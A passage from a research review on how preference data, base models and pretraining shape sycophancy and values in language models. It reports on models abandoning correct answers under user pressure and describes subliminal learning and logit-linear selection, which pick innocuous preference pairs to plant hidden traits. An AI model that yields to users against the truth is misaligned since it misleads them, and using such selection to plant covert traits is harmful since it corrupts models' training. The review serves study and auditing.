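| ORPO | 44.1% | 0.1% |
| APO-Down | 44.5% | 49% |

The results for IPO and APO-Down are hard to interpret because so many answers were unreadable. ORPO and the imitation run also used higher learning rates than DPO. Still, the broad result doesn't depend on any one method, so switching from DPO to another method that learns from the same pairs is unlikely to help.

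### A signal spread across the whole dataset

Blank and colleagues searched Olmo 3's preference data for bad examples that could have caused the sycophancy and that a developer could delete. They found almost none. Only 4% of the data consists of multi-turn conversations, and the user corrects the model on a fact in only 11 pairs. In those pairs, the user usually has a legitimate request, and both answers comply with it.

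An AI judge also checked whether the labels reward agreement more generally. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a user's premise, the labels favoured that answer 10.6% of the time if the premise was false and 87.3% of the time if it was true. By this measure, the labels were what a developer would want, but the student still became more willing to abandon correct answers.

The researchers next tried a filtering method that had worked on another unwanted behaviour. It measures how the model's activations on the test questions change between SFT and DPO, then removes the preference pairs in which the difference between the two answers most closely matches the direction of that change. In earlier work by Xiao and Aranguri, removing 30,000 pairs eliminated 63% of the other behaviour, but here removing 60,000 had little effect on sycophancy.

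Training on random subsets of the teacher-pair data helps explain the failure. With 10,000 pairs, the sycophancy rate was 14.3%, barely above the SFT model's. It rose to 27.3% with 50,000 pairs and 31.1% with 75,000, about the same as after the full DPO stage. A developer could therefore delete most of the roughly 260,000 pairs at random and still get a sycophantic model. A filter would need to be extremely good at finding the responsible pairs, which may not form a small group.

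The rate also rose roughly in step with how well the student learned to prefer the right answers, so using less data would lose some of the intended benefit too. Choosing different teachers looks more promising. Blank and colleagues also trained the student only on the half of the data that GPT-4.1 labelled, which mixes answers from many models. The student's rate was then 21.1%, much lower than with the single pair of Qwen teachers.

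### The same pairs on a different base

Tülu 3 starts from Llama 3.1, so Blank and colleagues could test whether their result depended on Olmo 3's base model. Tülu 3's official DPO stage lowered its sycophancy rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. From the official checkpoints alone, Llama 3.1 or Tülu 3's SFT might seem to protect the model from whatever happened to Olmo 3.

But when the researchers trained Tülu 3's SFT model on the Olmo 3 preference data instead, its rate rose to 28.6%. In log-odds, it rose by about 1.1, compared with 1.2 for Olmo 3 on the same data. They also kept Tülu 3's prompts and replaced the answers with ones from Qwen3-32B (preferred) and Qwen3-0.6B (rejected), which raised the rate to 27.0%. Most of the difference between the two official models therefore came from their preference data.

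This is good evidence for the weak claim, that the same preference data shift different base models in the same direction, and it suggests that the shifts can be similar in size. It doesn't establish the strong claim, because the two SFT models started with nearly the same rate of sycophancy and their SFT data overlap. No run in the study started from a much less sycophantic model, where the same shift in log-odds would have left little sycophancy.

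### Two studies of the same training stage

Yang and colleagues found that DPO raised sycophancy by only 3.3 percentage points on the official Olmo 3 checkpoints, while Blank and colleagues found that it more than doubled sycophancy on the same checkpoints. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the user says after the model answers.

Blank and colleagues also tested six objections that name a wrong answer, such as "No, the answer is B". The table compares the results for both kinds of objection with Yang and colleagues' results for the two subjects in SycEval. Each figure is the percentage of correct answers that became incorrect.

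| Test | Olmo 3, SFT | Olmo 3, DPO | Tülu 3, SFT | Tülu 3, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, no answer named | 12.5 | 31.6 | 11.4 | 7.0 |
| MMLU, wrong answer named | 97.5 | 96.7 | 71.4 | 61.2 |
| SycEval, mathematics | 46.9 | 53.5 | 27.6 | 23.0 |
| SycEval, medicine | 86.7 | 82.2 | 79.6 | 69.9 |

When the user names a wrong answer, Olmo 3 already gives in almost every time after SFT, so DPO can't increase the rate much. SycEval's challenges always name a wrong answer, so the small overall increase it reports for Olmo 3 after DPO is about what one would expect. That figure averages a rise in mathematics and a fall in medicine. For Tülu 3, DPO lowered the rate of giving in on all four tests, so the studies agree about that model.

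Scoring probably explains some of what remains. Blank and colleagues required single-letter answers and used the same questions for every model. Yang and colleagues let models write full answers, had an AI judge mark them, and challenged each checkpoint only on the questions it had answered correctly. If training enables a model to solve harder problems, those problems count towards its score, and it may have lower confidence in its answers to them.

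The studies point to different sources of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues show that Olmo 3's tendency to accept a wrong answer it is given is largely in place before preference tuning. But for plain objections, the SFT model is only about 40% as sycophantic as the DPO model, and the experiments with new answers show that preference data can raise or lower the rate. A developer who relied on only one of these tests could work on the wrong training stage.

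### Political and moral stances

Sycophancy is unusual in that it can increase even when the preferred answers don't visibly show it. A visible difference between the preferred and rejected answers seems to matter more for the positions models take on questions such as immigration and abortion. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked these positions through SFT and preference tuning in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

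They asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and collected five answers to each. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. The researchers call the change in the average probability of a stance its drift, so a drift of +0.10 in support means the average probability of support rose by 10 percentage points.

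SFT had a large and fast effect. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised neutrality on immigration by 0.38, and most of the change came within the first 9% of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support by 0.15. These shifts matched the training data, since 72.3% of WildChat's relevant examples were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. ChatGPT had been through preference tuning, so the neutral tone of the WildChat conversations may have come from preference labels, even though it appears here as an effect of SFT.

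The researchers then tuned these models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They describe the resulting drift as minimal, because the preferred and rejected answers usually differed in style or length and seldom in position. That description fits the results for abortion, where support rose by 0.05 to 0.11 on UltraFeedback depending on the tuning method. It fits climate change less well, since support rose by 0.20 with PPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm, here using a reward model) and by 0.27 with SimPO (a method similar to DPO that uses no reference model).

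Bhatia and colleagues built their own dataset to test whether a clearer difference in values would have more effect. For each of 9,453 prompts, Qwen2.5-72B wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. The researchers labelled the supporting answers as preferred in one version and the opposing answers as preferred in the other. The table compares drift in support for immigration after training on UltraFeedback and after training on the version where supporting answers were preferred.

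| Method | UltraFeedback | Supporting answers preferred |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| DPO | +0.02 | +0.53 |
| SimPO | +0.18 | +0.15 |

The wider gap in values made a very large difference under DPO and apparently none under PPO or SimPO. The two columns may start from different SFT models, so small differences between them mean little, but PPO and SimPO clearly didn't respond as DPO did. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's result to the KL penalty, and a smaller penalty did allow more drift. They suggest that SimPO stops training the model towards the preferred answer once that answer is ahead by a fixed margin. Labels that clearly favour a stance therefore don't guarantee that the model will adopt it.

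Reversing the labels under DPO moved the model towards opposing immigration, but opposition did not become its main stance. The paper gives the figure as 0.46, though its notation labels this as support. The SFT model had rarely opposed immigration, so the log-odds formula predicts this asymmetry. For example, an increase of 3 in log-odds takes a stance from 30% to 90%, but from 5% to only 51%. A base model or SFT dataset that makes a stance rare can therefore limit how common the same preference data make it.

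These results are compatible with the hidden effect Blank and colleagues found. In UltraFeedback, answers from many different models appear on both sides, so preferred and rejected answers may not differ consistently in political values, even in hidden ways. In the Qwen pairs, one teacher wrote every preferred answer, and any stable difference between the two teachers could add up over 125,000 examples. Someone could test this explanation by having two teachers with opposite political views answer only questions unrelated to politics.

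### Changing the judge's instructions

Bhattacharjee and colleagues started each training run from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model and changed the criteria an AI judge used to score its answers during reinforcement learning. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness or social harmony, they did one run with criteria that emphasised the value and another with criteria that emphasised its opposite. The criteria for social harmony even rewarded models that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

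After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.88% with the emphasised values and 36.93% with their opposites, a difference of 2.95 points. The difference was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at almost 6 points. It had grown from 1.66 points at step 500, so longer training might have widened it.

The criteria influenced the behaviour but didn't account for most of it. Even models rewarded for the opposite of these values agreed inappropriately more than a third of the time, and a neutral judge produced a rate of 37.89%. Twenty values chosen at random, rather than for being likely to encourage agreement, increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

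### Whether a hidden signal needs a particular base

The experiments with Qwen teachers raise the possibility that training data carry traits in a form that only some student models can pick up. If so, changing the base model could remove a behaviour without changing the labels. This happens in *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025.

In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains more than numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often answers cats. Cloud and colleagues report on Anthropic's alignment blog that the effect is not reliable when teacher and student have different base models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass preferences to each other, probably because both started from the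 same checkpoint. The numbers seem to contain patterns that pass on a preference only when the student is closely related to the teacher.

Even when the teacher and student share a base model, subliminal learning often fails. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect depends heavily on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest when these matrices were of intermediate size and disappeared when all the weights were trained. It also depended on the prompt. One Qwen student named wolves in about 50% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in only 13% with no system prompt, close to the 9% measured before training. The paper found no effect in Llama 3.1.

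Whether the effect depends on LoRA is still disputed. A later LessWrong post, *subliminal learning happens at every rank*, reports that it appears at every matrix size with suitable training settings and enough distinct examples. Neither result changes the finding about different base models.

Preference data can carry hidden signals in another way. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, introduced logit-linear selection, which picks out ordinary preference pairs that will together teach a chosen trait. The method starts with an instruction describing the trait, such as a love of owls, and gives each pair a weight:

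weight = (log-probability gap with the instruction) − (log-probability gap without it)

The gap is the log-probability that a teacher model assigns to the preferred answer minus the log-probability it assigns to the rejected one. A pair's weight is the amount by which the instruction increases this gap. If the instruction raises the preferred answer's log-probability by 2 and the rejected answer's by 0.5, the weight is 1.5. The researchers adjust the weights for length, keep the pairs with the highest weights, and train a student model on them with DPO. The student then tends to behave as if it had received the instruction, even though none of the pairs has to mention owls.

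This effect does transfer between models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), which reuses the method, reports that selected pairs strengthen the trait even when the student and the teacher that selected them are different models. It also presents SALVE, a tool that can recover a written description of the hidden trait from the pairs. This might help developers audit preference data whose individual examples look harmless.

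One explanation, from MIT lecture notes, treats fine-tuning as movement in a space of representations that prompts and answers share. Each selected pair moves the student only slightly towards the trait, but thousands of these small shifts add up. The notes describe this as amplifying tendencies the student already has rather than teaching it something new. If different language models relate answers to traits in similar ways, because they learned from similar human text, pairs selected with one model should also work on another. This reasoning doesn't extend to lists of numbers, which have no such shared meaning. The account suggests that an unusual enough corpus could weaken the transfer, but it gives no reason to expect an ordinary change of model family to do so.

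*Subliminal Learning Across Models* found that meaningful text also transferred preferences from one model to another. Qwen, OLMo and Gemma students picked up a liking for particular leaders or places from ordinary-looking answers, though the paper acknowledges that the text still contained related associations.

Blank and colleagues tried logit-linear selection on the Olmo 3 data, using an instruction to yield to social pressure. Students trained on the 25,000 highest-weighted pairs were at most 3 points more sycophantic than students trained on 25,000 random ones. The same method increased sycophancy on Tulu 2.5, an older preference dataset. The researchers infer that nearly all of the Qwen pairs carry some of the signal, so selecting among them has little effect. The test used the same Olmo 3 model as teacher and student, so it doesn't show whether the selected pairs would make a different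 base model more sycophantic.

Their main experiments do provide that evidence. The teachers were Qwen models, and the students came from two other families, Olmo and Llama. The Olmo 3 runs also trained all the weights, the condition under which Nief and colleagues saw subliminal learning disappear. The sycophancy signal therefore behaves much more like the one in logit-linear selection than the one in number sequences. A laboratory that replaced its base model could lose a quirk passed on through number sequences, but preference pairs like these would probably make the new model more sycophantic too.

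## Experiments that change the base model and keep the tuning data

The reverse experiment tunes several base models on the same data and compares the results. If the tuning data alone determines a behaviour, all the models should show it to the same degree after tuning, however much they differed before. If the base model matters too, some of the original difference should remain.

The labels can have an effect even if the tuned models still differ. Under the ideal formula for preference tuning, a shared reward adds the same amount to every model's log-odds on a given prompt. Two models that differ by 1.5 in log-odds before tuning still differ by 1.5 afterwards, even if the labels made both far more sycophantic. Tuned assistants' rates of a behaviour should converge only when tuning is strong enough to push them all close to 0% or 100%.

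Convergence is more plausible for reward models. To build one, a developer usually takes a language model, replaces its output layer with one that produces a score, and trains it to predict labellers' choices. This training usually has no KL penalty tying the model to its starting point, so with enough data, two reward models trained on the same labels should agree about the kinds of answers those labels cover. They may still disagree about other answers, where their scores depend on what each language model learned earlier.

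### Love and freedom in reward models

Christian and colleagues looked for such disagreements with questions that have one-word answers, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer, which gives a complete ranking without sampling. Earlier work used this method on two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

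Christian and colleagues then tested ten leading public reward models on 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing instead of the best. They compared the ranks of words from a dictionary that psychologists validated. Its agency words, such as "success" and "ability", concern an individual's goals, and its communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships.

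When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing, so the scores seem to depend on what the words mean as answers, not just on how familiar each word is to the model.

The effect was moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Both groups of models had more communion words (words about relationships) than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was larger for Gemma-based models. They averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

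A second dictionary, which covers five moral themes, gave less consistent results. Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher both as the best thing in the world and as the worst, and Llama-based models did the same with words about authority. These rankings are therefore hard to interpret as preferences for those values.

### The same labels pushing in opposite directions

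Public reward models differ in size and training as well as in their base, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical settings and data for both. They trained one model from each base on Skywork, a dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs, and others on samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a separate collection, Unified Feedback.

In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint, after 1,000 training steps. It narrowed over the next few thousand steps but persisted until training ended at step 9,578. As it narrowed, the Gemma model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama model's scores rose for "marriages" and "families" and fell for "accuracy" and "decision".

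The same labels therefore moved the two models in opposite directions, apparently because the labels favoured a balance between the two starting points. A researcher might conclude that this dataset teaches models to value agency after studying only Gemma, or communion after studying only Llama. The weak claim, that the same data push every base in the same direction, seems to fail here. It holds in the ideal formula because the reward is fixed, but these experiments train the reward itself.

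The final gap between Llama and Gemma shrank with more data and faded at roughly 100,000 pairs. Which of the two datasets the pairs came from made little difference. But the runs on fewer pairs also had fewer training steps. With two passes through the data and 16 pairs per step, the run on 13,000 pairs had about 1,600 steps, which is less training than it took for the gap between the Skywork models to stop narrowing. The number of pairs and the amount of training may therefore each explain part of the result.

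Two comparisons suggest that 100,000 pairs is not a general threshold. Christian and colleagues trained a third set of reward models on Qwen2.5 3B, and these favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma models did. The gap between the Qwen models and those trained on the other two base models did not close at the largest data size, and it may have widened during training on Skywork.

The other comparison uses two public reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, trained on about 632,000 preference pairs. They still showed a striking gap, but their training included a regulariser, an extra term that preserves the original model's ability to write text, and this may have preserved its values too. Christian and colleagues say that more targeted experiments would be needed to separate the regulariser's effect from the base model's.

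### Tracing the gap back to pretraining

These experiments started from instruction-tuned releases rather than true base models, so Google's and Meta's own tuning data might have caused the difference. To check this, Christian and colleagues measured the probability that the released models and their untuned versions assigned to each agency and communion word as an answer. The untuned versions already showed the difference, so pretraining probably produced at least part of it.

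They also used a mathematical result that appeared in the previous section, where the log-ratio between two teachers' probabilities served as the reward a student would learn. The log-ratio between Llama's and Gemma's probabilities can likewise be treated as the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. In raw form this measure is dominated by junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it:

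weighted score = average of the two probabilities × log(Llama's probability / Gemma's probability)

If Llama gives a word a probability of 40% and Gemma gives it 10%, the score is 0.25 × 1.39, or about 0.35. If the probabilities are 0.01% and 0.00001%, the log-ratio is five times as large, but the score is only about 0.0003.

In the comparison between the two small models on the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored highest of all tokens and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion). The gap generally grew with model size, so there is little reason to expect it to disappear in larger models.

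The inherited bias could matter more for an assistant than for a reward model alone, because laboratories often build both from the same model family. Suppose that, before tuning, Llama's log-odds of answering "Freedom" rather than "Love" are 1 higher than Gemma's. If both assistants learn from the same reward model, the difference remains 1 whatever β is. But if each learns from a reward model built on its own family, and the Llama reward model scores "Freedom" relative to "Love" 0.3 higher than the Gemma one does, the difference after tuning is 1 + 0.3/β. That is 1.6 at β = 0.5 and 4 at β = 0.1, so stronger tuning (a lower β) would magnify the difference between the bases.

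Christian and colleagues did not tune any assistants with their reward models, so this is a prediction from the formula. They also trained only one reward model for each combination of base and data, so it is hard to judge how much the gaps would vary by chance. Single words are an unusual kind of answer, although Christian and colleagues cite earlier work in which longer high-scoring answers showed the same pattern. Preference datasets contain few requests to name the greatest thing in the world in one word, so the base may have more influence here than on the longer answers that labellers usually compare.

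### Honest and kind feedback

A second group, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), tuned the assistants themselves and tested a behaviour closer to sycophancy. Their paper, *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, studied how models balance honesty against kindness. In a typical question, someone has baked a cake, and the speaker thinks it deserves one star out of five. The model picks what the speaker would say from eight options: four descriptions and their negations.

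Calling the cake terrible would be honest but hurtful, and calling it amazing would be kind but false. People who want to be both honest and kind often choose something like "not amazing", which gives away less but still hints at the truth. A model of polite speech from cognitive science describes this choice with a weighted sum:

value of a remark = a × information + b × kindness + c × self-presentation

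Information is how well a listener could infer the speaker's real opinion from the remark. Kindness is how favourable the inferred opinion would be. Self-presentation is how clearly the remark shows the balance between honesty and kindness the speaker wants to be seen to strike. This balance, φ, runs from 0 (entirely kind) to 1 (entirely informative). The speaker is more likely to choose remarks with a higher total value.

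Researchers can estimate a, b, c and φ from many choices. For human participants, φ was 0.49 when they were told to be informative and 0.37 when told to be kind.

Murthy and colleagues trained every combination of two starting models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), two preference datasets (UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF) and two tuning methods (DPO and PPO), giving eight runs. Each run began with SFT on the preferred answers from its dataset, followed by one pass of preference tuning. They estimated the four quantities at regular checkpoints during preference tuning.

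As one might expect, UltraFeedback, which rewards truthfulness and following instructions, led both models to put more weight on information than HH-RLHF did, and HH-RLHF, which emphasises helpfulness and harmlessness, led both to put more weight on kindness. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training.

But with every dataset and tuning method tested, Qwen still gave more weight to information and less to self-presentation than Llama did, and it usually gave less weight to kindness. Murthy and colleagues conclude that the starting model sets a path that the preference data then shift, and that the starting model may matter more than the dataset or the tuning method.

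The one exception was φ under PPO, which ended near 0.7 in all four runs. Under DPO, φ rose almost to 1 for Qwen and stayed more balanced for Llama. In the PPO runs, a single existing reward model, ArmoRM, scored every answer, so the datasets could not change the reward. Under DPO, each assistant learned its own implicit reward from the pairs. The shared reward model may therefore have brought the two assistants closer together on φ. However, the other three quantities did not converge under PPO, so a shared reward is not enough in general to make assistants converge.

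Murthy and colleagues also suggest that a sycophantic speaker would have a low φ, a high weight on self-presentation, and low weights on information and kindness. Such a speaker wants to seem kind more than to be kind or honest. Several commercial models fitted this description when prompted to make the listener feel good. Under DPO, Llama was closer to it than Qwen on every quantity except kindness. That doesn't establish that Llama was more sycophantic, since nobody has checked the description against a direct test of sycophancy.

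The starting models are a bigger problem in this study than in Christian and colleagues' work. Qwen and Llama had both already been through their developers' instruction and preference tuning, and Murthy and colleagues did not test the untuned versions. The lasting difference between the two models could therefore come from Alibaba's and Meta's earlier preference data. If so, the result would show that one round of preference tuning doesn't erase another, but it would be little evidence about pretraining. The study could also understate the difference between the bases, because SFT on the same preferred answers may have made the two models more alike before the first measurement.

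### Swapping the instruction data

The best-known evidence for the influence of pretraining comes from studies of cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgement that people make and language models often reproduce. One is the certainty effect. Many people prefer a guaranteed $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but reverse that preference when both chances are divided by four, choosing a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000.

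Early measurements suggested that tuning causes the bias. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) scored models from −1 to 1, where positive numbers mean a human-like bias and zero means none. On the certainty effect, OpenAI's original GPT-3 scored 0.00, an instruction-tuned successor scored 0.24, and a later version also trained with RLHF scored 0.67. Mistral 7B rose from 0.03 to 0.29 with instruction tuning. As with sycophancy, however, a bias that appears during tuning may depend on something the model learned earlier.

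In *Planted in Pretraining*, three of the same four researchers tested this by swapping the tuning data between two models. OLMo-7B is normally tuned on the instruction dataset Tulu-2, and T5-11B on Flan. Itzhak and colleagues trained each model on each dataset with three random seeds, which made 12 tuned models. They measured 32 biases in each, mostly with 1,000 test cases per bias. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked what share of a budget to allocate, with or without first asking whether it should be more than 74%.

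Both datasets consist of example answers for the model to imitate and contain no preference labels, so the experiment can't show whether a different base model would be less affected by preference data. Imitation may also influence behaviour less than preference training does, as it did in Blank and colleagues' experiments on Olmo 3.

Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as the coordinates of a point and tested whether the points grouped by base model or by instruction data. They measured this with silhouette scores, which run from −1 to 1 and are higher when points lie closer to their own group than to the other. The table also includes a finer comparison that used 6,000 scores per model, one for each test scenario.

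| Grouping | Silhouette, 32 scores | Silhouette, 6,000 scores |
|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Best two groups found by an algorithm | 0.104 | 0.052 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

The base model clearly explains more than the instruction data, and an algorithm that was not given the models' origins grouped them almost the same way as grouping by base model. But the groups are loose, since two models with different bases were on average only 12% further apart than two with the same base. For instruction data, the difference was 4%. In the finer comparison, grouping by instruction data was also statistically significant. Itzhak and colleagues' statement that biases mainly originate in pretraining fairly describes which factor was larger, but most of the variation between these models followed neither factor closely.

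### Different answers for different biases

The overall grouping also hides that some biases varied with the instruction data. The table gives scores for four of the biases, averaged over three seeds. Itzhak and colleagues treat scores between about −0.09 and 0.09 as indistinguishable from zero.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
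| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Information bias | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.45 |

The framing effect, in which the wording of a choice changes the decision, depended almost entirely on the base model. So did belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, varied with the instruction data instead. All six models trained on Tulu-2 scored higher on it than all six trained on Flan, although the lowest Tulu-2 score was only 0.01 above the highest Flan score. Information bias, the tendency to seek information that can't affect a decision, was strong only when T5 was trained on Flan.

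With 32 biases and three seeds, some of these patterns could be luck. Seeds sometimes gave very different results. On status quo bias, the three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. Still, the table suggests that a conclusion about biases in general may not hold for a particular bias. A developer worried about loss aversion might do better to change the instruction data, even though the overall results point to pretraining as the stronger influence.

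The training method may also have exaggerated the base's influence. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The resulting models only partly matched the official versions, whose developers had trained all the weights, with correlations across the biases of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. On the framing effect, the official OLMo and T5 models scored 0.35 and 0.44, so the large difference between the bases in the table may be partly due to the training method. The opposite signs on belief bias are better supported, since the official models scored −0.32 and 0.50.

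Itzhak and colleagues also tested six models that other developers had fully fine-tuned, three based on Llama 2 7B and three on Mistral 7B. Some were trained on Tulu-2 and the others on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Grouping the models by base gave a silhouette score of 0.096, compared with 0.014 for grouping by instruction data. This points in the same direction as the main experiment, and LoRA can't explain it because these models were fully fine-tuned. However, there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even a perfect grouping would have a one in ten chance of arising by luck.

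### Does architecture matter on its own?

OLMo and T5 differ in size and pretraining corpus as well as architecture, so architecture may not explain the difference in their biases. The Llama 2 and Mistral result suggests that biases can differ without a large difference in architecture, since their designs are much more similar.

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. In a standard transformer, attention layers give the model direct access to earlier tokens. A recurrent layer instead keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it with each new token. Merrill and colleagues built a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 in which recurrent layers replaced three quarters of the attention layers. They then tuned it on the same instruction data and preference pairs as Olmo 3 7B. Blank and colleagues found that these preference pairs increase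 sycophancy.

The preference pairs affected the two models quite differently. The table gives scores before and after DPO. AlpacaEval measures how often an AI judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's. MATH and AIME are sets of mathematical problems, and MMLU is the exam Blank and colleagues took their questions from.

| Test | Olmo 3, SFT | Olmo 3, DPO | Hybrid, SFT | Hybrid, DPO |
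|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 21.8 | 43.3 | 25.6 | 56.3 |
| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 66.7 | 72.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 8.8 | 10.2 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 69.1 | 71.9 | 73.6 |

After SFT, the hybrid was slightly ahead on both sets of mathematical problems, but the transformer then gained far more from DPO. On AlpacaEval, the hybrid gained more, by about 1.3 in log-odds compared with 1.0 for the transformer. Longer answers are probably not the explanation, because Ai2's *Olmo 3 7B Instruct DPO*, the model's documentation, lists the same Olmo 3 scores under a version of the test that corrects for length. (Ai2 is the Allen Institute for AI.)

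In Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, the Olmo team guess that the hybrid is "a sufficiently different student model" for training data from stronger teachers. If so, changing the architecture could also change how much sycophancy a student learns from a pair of teachers. But the preference pairs have large effects on both models, so these scores show no sign that the hybrid is immune to them.

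The comparison isn't fully controlled. Ai2 (2026) describes the hybrid's pretraining data as "an improved data mix", and an earlier SFT stage on written-out reasoning used new examples. Merrill and colleagues also found that the hybrid's scores fell sharply without two software settings, because small rounding errors can build up in recurrent layers. Some of the shortfall in mathematics may therefore come from how the model was run rather than from what it learned.

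Merrill and colleagues did not test sycophancy, and they leave the effect of the architecture on safety to future work. Anyone could run the sycophancy test fairly easily, because Ai2's *OLMo Hybrid 7B* lists public checkpoints of both models after SFT and after DPO. Testing the hybrid with Blank and colleagues' objections would show whether its sycophancy also more than doubles.

Merrill and colleagues note that purely recurrent models struggle to copy and recall earlier text because they store it in a summary of fixed size. If models rely partly on copying when they repeat an answer after an objection that gives no reason, or when they adopt a user's suggestion, weaker copying could change either behaviour without changing the tendency to defer. The effect should be smaller in a hybrid model, which keeps some attention layers, and smaller still in a short conversation.

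*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) provides other evidence on architecture by comparing finished models. It studied how sycophancy develops as reasoning models write out their thoughts, using models from the Llama and Qwen families and a hybrid called Falcon-H1R. In all of them, sycophancy became easier to predict as the reasoning progressed. In the Llama model, internal activations predicted it 15.2 percentage points better than the text alone, whereas in Falcon-H1R the text predicted it 8.7 points better than the activations. The paper attributes the Llama result to that model's architecture, but the models also learned from different data, which could explain the contrast equally well.

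The same objection applies to most comparisons of released models. Merrill and colleagues raise it themselves about recurrent, hybrid and mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token), because developers trained these models on different datasets and amounts of text. No published study seems to have given the same preference data to a transformer and a matched state-space model (a type of recurrent model) and compared their sycophancy. Nor does any seem to have done this with diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. Claims that sycophancy would survive any change of architecture therefore rest on theory and on experiments with transformers.

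### A lasting difference is not a missing behaviour

Christian, Murthy, Itzhak and their colleagues all found differences between base models that persisted after tuning on the same data. This is evidence that preference data do not overwrite everything that came before. Removing a behaviour that the labels teach is a different result, which would require a new base to stay free of the behaviour after the same tuning.

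Suppose two base models give in to mistaken users 5% and 20% of the time after SFT, and the same preference pairs then raise both rates by 1.2 in log-odds, the shift that Blank and colleagues measured in Olmo 3. The rates become 15% and 45%. The difference between the models in log-odds is unchanged, but both are now much more sycophantic. A study designed like Murthy and colleagues' would therefore find that the base model matters, while a study that changed the labels would find that the data matters, and both would be correct. A developer who wanted a rate below 5% would still have to find a much better base model or change the labels.

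The few results on behaviours that the labels visibly encourage are consistent with this. Training on HH-RLHF led both Qwen and Llama to put more weight on kindness than training on UltraFeedback did. Blank and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 preference pairs raised sycophancy about as much in a Llama-based model as in Olmo 3 itself. Changing the base model did not prevent the effect in either case.

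However, only a handful of model families have been tested this way, and all of them were trained on broad collections of human text. They may therefore be similar in ways that matter for sycophancy, such as how often people in the text defer to a confident speaker. Before preference tuning, a base model trained on a deliberately chosen or filtered corpus could differ from these models much more than Llama differs from Qwen.

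## Experiments that change the pretraining corpus

Changing only the pretraining text, while keeping the network and training recipe fixed, is a cleaner experiment than swapping Llama for Qwen. Developers can filter out unwanted passages, add useful ones, or keep everything and mark each passage with a score.

Filtering to reduce sycophancy might mean deleting fawning forum replies. Adding might mean writing thousands of documents in which someone kindly corrects a friend's mistake, for example by telling them that the capital of Australia is Canberra. Marking might mean putting one label before passages that flatter and another before passages that don't, then putting the second label before the finished model's answers.

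Changing the pretraining corpus tests whether a corpus can remove a behaviour learned from preference data only if the model is then tuned on preference labels that reward that behaviour. If the labels discourage the behaviour or rarely involve it, a low rate of the behaviour after tuning shows only that the corpus helps when the labels don't reward it.

### Scoring and rewriting text

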